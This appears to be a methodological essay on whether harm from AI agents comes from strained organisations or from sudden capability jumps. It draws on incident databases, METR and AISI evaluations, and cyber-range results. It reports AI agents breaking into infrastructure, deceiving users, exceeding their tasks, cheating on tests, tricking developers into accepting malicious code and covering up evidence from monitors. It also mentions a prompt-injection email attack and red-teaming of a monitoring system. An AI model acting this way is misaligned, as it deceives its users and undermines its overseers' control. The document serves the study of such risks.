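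A company could hold the model fixed by giving the same agent to many teams and randomly assigning some of them heavier use or fewer reviewers. More incidents in those teams would favour the near-term account, while equal rates across the teams would make the model's own abilities a more likely cause. Some existing results come close to this design. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people's catch rate fell within a single session, much too quickly for progress in AI to explain. OpenAI made its research model far less likely to break into infrastructure by changing only the instructions and software around it.

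Researchers can hold the organisation fixed by giving people either an older or a newer model for the same job. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and they had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model). The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so it worked 1.8 times as fast.

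The pilot measured a benefit, but researchers could measure harm the same way, by counting the planted faults each group let through. They would need to hide which model each person was using, because people might check a famous new model less carefully, and the extra faults would then come from automation bias instead of the model's abilities.

It is better still to vary both the model and the organisation, because each can multiply the other's effect. Suppose a trial produced these numbers of harmful incidents per 1,000 agent runs:

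| | Well-staffed organisation | Strained organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 | 2 |
| Newer model | 3 | 20 |

Starting from the worst case, better staffing would prevent 17 of the 20 incidents (85%), and going back to the older model would prevent 18 (90%). These shares add up to 175%, so the harm can't be divided into a percentage due to capability and a percentage due to the organisation. It is more useful to know that either remedy alone would prevent most of the incidents. If the bottom row had been 19 and 20, only the change of model would have helped much.

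Companies sometimes run a rough test of this kind when they withdraw a model. Harm that depends on the model's abilities should stop soon after an older model replaces the withdrawn one. If the harm is a change in people, such as a firm false belief or a lost skill, it should fade slowly or remain. But harm can also stop quickly when capability didn't cause it. The flattery that ended when OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 GPT-4o update, for example, is hard to attribute to a large gain in ability.

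Withdrawing a model can give misleading evidence because companies tend to do it after an unusually bad week, and the next week would probably have been better anyway. Withdrawing the model from randomly chosen groups of users at different times would solve this. People also have to use the replacement as much as they used the original, or exposure will fall along with capability.

### Whether warnings came early

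Long-standing warnings favour the near-term account because they show that people had time to act, as OpenAI's staff had before the July break-in. If a sudden gain caused the harm, there should be few warnings, or a cluster of them shortly beforehand.

Hindsight makes this test unreliable unless investigators also look at periods when nothing went wrong. They could mix alerts from before an incident with alerts from months without one, hide the outcomes, and ask experienced staff which alerts needed action. If the staff picked as many from the uneventful months, the alerts before the incident were weaker warnings than they now seem.

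If there were no warnings, the danger may have arisen suddenly, nobody may have been looking, or the AI may have hidden the signs. The last possibility is becoming more serious. In October 2026, METR reported in its *Updates* that an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. The same month, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An empty log is therefore good evidence of a sudden danger only if the AI could not have altered the log.

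### Harm per hour and harm per model

Totals also mix up how dangerous AI is with how much people use it. Suppose incidents rise from 10 to 30 in a year while the hours that agents work grow fivefold. Incidents per hour have then fallen by 40%, to 3/5 of the earlier rate. These figures are not evidence that the agents have become more dangerous, although people still have to deal with three times as many incidents.

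With so few incidents, the true rate may have risen rather than fallen. If incidents occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the new rate runs from 0.29 to 1.23 times the old one. The estimated change also depends on whether the rate is measured per hour or per action. If agents now take twice as many actions an hour, the rate per action has fallen by 70%.

Comparing the incident rate with model release dates is more informative. If a company records 6 incidents per million agent-hours in each of three quarters, releases a new model, and then records 11 in each of the next three, the rise coincides with the change of model. If the rate instead climbs from 6 to 8 to 10 while everyone uses the same model, something in the model's surroundings must be changing.

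The incident rate can rise between releases without a feedback loop or organisational strain, because criminals learn new ways to attack AI agents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) mentions one such attack, in which security testers extracted private information from an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email that contained malicious instructions.

### Reporting bias and changing definitions

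A count can also rise because people have become better at finding incidents. If developers noticed 20% of incidents last year and 60% this year, the count would triple even if the agents behaved the same way. One developer's disclosure can lead to another's. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI had admitted to one. OpenAI's new procedure for publishing incidents within days should raise the count again, and that increase would reflect better reporting.

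The number of entries in a public incident database depends on what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry, *Incident 1633*, for 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet. The actions began on 26 July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, many of which reportedly involved trying to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. AISI contained the activity and found no resulting harm. The database also groups later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first report, so the number of entries would barely change if a familiar kind of incident became ten times as common.

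Dates cause a similar problem. Editors added 109 entries to the database between February and April 2026, but Atherton (2026) cautions in *AI Incident Roundup* that not all of them describe events from those months. A graph of new entries therefore partly reflects how quickly editors work.

A developer could measure the trend more reliably by grading the same number of randomly chosen agent transcripts every month under the same written rules. If the rules had to change, it could regrade transcripts from a few earlier months under the new ones.

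### A real jump or a test that flips

Swapping models can show that capability matters, but not that it rose suddenly. Researchers need to know how much better the new model is to show a sudden rise, and the most striking tests can exaggerate the difference.

The best recent example is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took AISI five months to build. AISI planted a weakness in its earlier networks but not in Zero Energy, which follows many recommended security practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while an older one never did. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

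| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had expected the network to hold out for much longer. The models had some advantages that real attackers would lack: AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But these conditions don't explain why the newer models succeeded and the older one failed.

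A test that requires a long chain of steps can flip from fail to pass after a modest improvement. If an attack has n steps and the model completes each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. AISI's easier network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps:

| Reliability on each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
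| 99.5% | 85% |

A model that improved steadily down the first column would appear useless for a long time and then suddenly become dangerous. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts but averaged 22 of the 32 steps, AISI reports, so its failed attempts had often gone a long way. A later version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard, its reliability per step would have needed to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%. (With ten attempts each, the difference could also be luck.)

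Tests that measure degrees of success give a fuller picture of the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave both models 226 hacking challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
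| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The number solved rose from 34 to 86, a large gain but much smaller than a jump from no successes to all successes. The gain was also uneven, as the two models scored nearly the same (51% and 52%) on a separate set of tasks that involved avoiding detection. The difficulty labels are imperfect, because Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Together, the two sets of results suggest a real and rapid rise in hacking ability, which the pass-or-fail test exaggerated.

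In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring had created many of these jumps. A model that gets all but one digit of a sum right scores zero if only a perfect answer counts. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, scores rose smoothly with model size.

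Their reply is a good reason to look at partial scores, but it doesn't make abrupt results harmless, because some harms are all-or-nothing too. A burglar who can open three of the four locks on a safe gets nothing until they learn to open the fourth. Smooth progress in a model's skills can therefore cause a sudden change in the damage it can do.

### Comparing a jump with the trend

The size of a jump is easier to judge against past progress. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the longest time horizon among available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. An earlier set of tasks gave 165 days for the period since 2023, so the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

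On METR's measure, the length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown rapidly without an obvious break. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues found leading models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

A doubling time shows how large an ordinary improvement should be:

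expected gain = 2^(time since the last model / doubling time)

Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to be well ahead of the trend in time horizons, but this might have been only measurement error. It came out in February 2026 with an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, from two months earlier. With a doubling time of 131 days, two months should have multiplied the time horizon by 1.4, to a little over 8 hours. That figure is within METR's confidence interval for the new model, which the newsletter Understanding AI points out ran from 5 to 66 hours.

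A jump can also be too large for a test to measure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or a new, faster trend, partly because its tasks were almost too easy to show the models' limits. The longest task takes a human 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set METR used until this autumn.

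A smooth trend can also hide abrupt changes on individual tasks, because it averages over many of them. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If one of the tasks it always failed had been dangerous, the average would have given little warning before a new model mastered it.

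Smooth progress can also be fast. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, which would be sudden for a government that needs a year to pass a rule.

A jump in one field may not extend to others. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A rise in test scores is weak evidence of a general jump unless performance on ordinary work also improves, though hacking ability can still do great harm by itself.

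Another check is to give the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more attempts and a larger token budget. AISI finds that recent models keep improving on its simulated networks when allowed to process more text. If GPT-5.6 Sol could take over Zero Energy with ten times the budget, the newer models would be using fewer tokens to do something the older model could already do. If it still failed, the case for a new ability would be stronger.

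### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the most detailed public collection of agent misbehaviour, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests | 18 |
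| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR scored each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the records of its actions, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it. This gives some support to the near-term account, because ordinary good practice would have been enough to catch the behaviour.

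The list can't show how common such behaviour is or whether it is increasing. METR chose its 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated, and nobody knows how many hours of use produced the other 26. The list is also a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic supplied almost half the cases because it publishes detailed reports, while a company that published nothing would have no cases on the list. Thirteen of Anthropic's cases involve Mythos Preview and only one involves the less capable Opus 4.6, but that difference could come as easily from how closely Anthropic examined each model and how much it wrote about it as from the models' capabilities. METR also cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents.

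### Root-cause investigations

A thorough investigation of one incident can reveal more about its cause than a long list of incidents. A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July break-in, METR called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out what the agents did, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedies would address the cause.

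Investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, varying the model and its surroundings separately. They would also need full transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. The strongest test METR suggests is ablation, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. This could show how much OpenAI's accidental rewards for shortcuts contributed to the July break-in.

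Investigating an incident would take weeks or months, and one case would not show how often the same cause operates elsewhere. Most of METR's questions concern the agent, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered only the agents' side of the July incident. To test for organisational strain, investigators should also ask how many other alerts the on-call staff had in the week of the incident, who had seen earlier warnings and who had the authority to stop the work.

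Databases are a poor substitute for such investigations. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, a record in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the break-ins by Anthropic's models to misconfigured test environments. That agrees with Anthropic's account, but an AI wrote both the summary and the reasons for classifying the event as an incident. The record helps people find the event but adds no independent evidence about its cause.

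### Testing institutions as well as models

Much near-term harm would not appear in an incident list, because no single output is bad enough to report. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) gives the example of a government agency that asks for public comments. One comment written with AI does no damage, but a million polite, relevant ones could be more than the agency can read. Officials who treat a well-argued letter as a sign that its author cares deeply would also misjudge public opinion, even if every letter came from a real person.

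One proposal is to add system-level evaluation to tests of individual models, including simulations that put institutions under stress before a real crisis. In an exercise, for example, an agency could give its staff a growing number of AI-written comments and record how long they take to reply and how many important points they miss. Because the model stays the same, any decline in performance would come from volume. Repeating the exercise with a newer model would show whether better writing makes the problem worse.

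Most of these evaluations are still proposals. A simulation's results also depend on its designers' assumptions about how officials would adapt, for example by limiting comment length or using AI to sort comments. Exercises with real staff would be more convincing, though they can't reproduce years of gradual dependence on AI.

The table lists the account that each observation would favour, provided that definitions and reporting have stayed the same.

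| Observation | Account it favours |
|---|---|
| Total incidents rise | Neither |
| The same model does more harm where use is heavier or reviewers are overloaded | Near-term |
| An older model does as much harm in the same setting | Near-term |
| Only the newest model does the harm, even in well-run organisations | Sudden gain, if its ability also rose much faster than the trend |
| Harm is common only when a newer model meets a strained organisation | Both together |
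| Harm continues long after an older model replaces the newer one | Near-term |
| Staff had clear, related warnings months earlier | Near-term |
| Reliable logs contain no warnings | Sudden gain |
| Harm per hour climbs between model releases | Near-term, unless attackers have learned new tricks |
| Harm per hour jumps when a new model arrives, then stays level | Sudden gain, unless the models differ mainly in manner |
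| One pass-or-fail test flips | Neither, without partial scores |
| Graded tests and real work in several fields rise far above trend together | Sudden gain |
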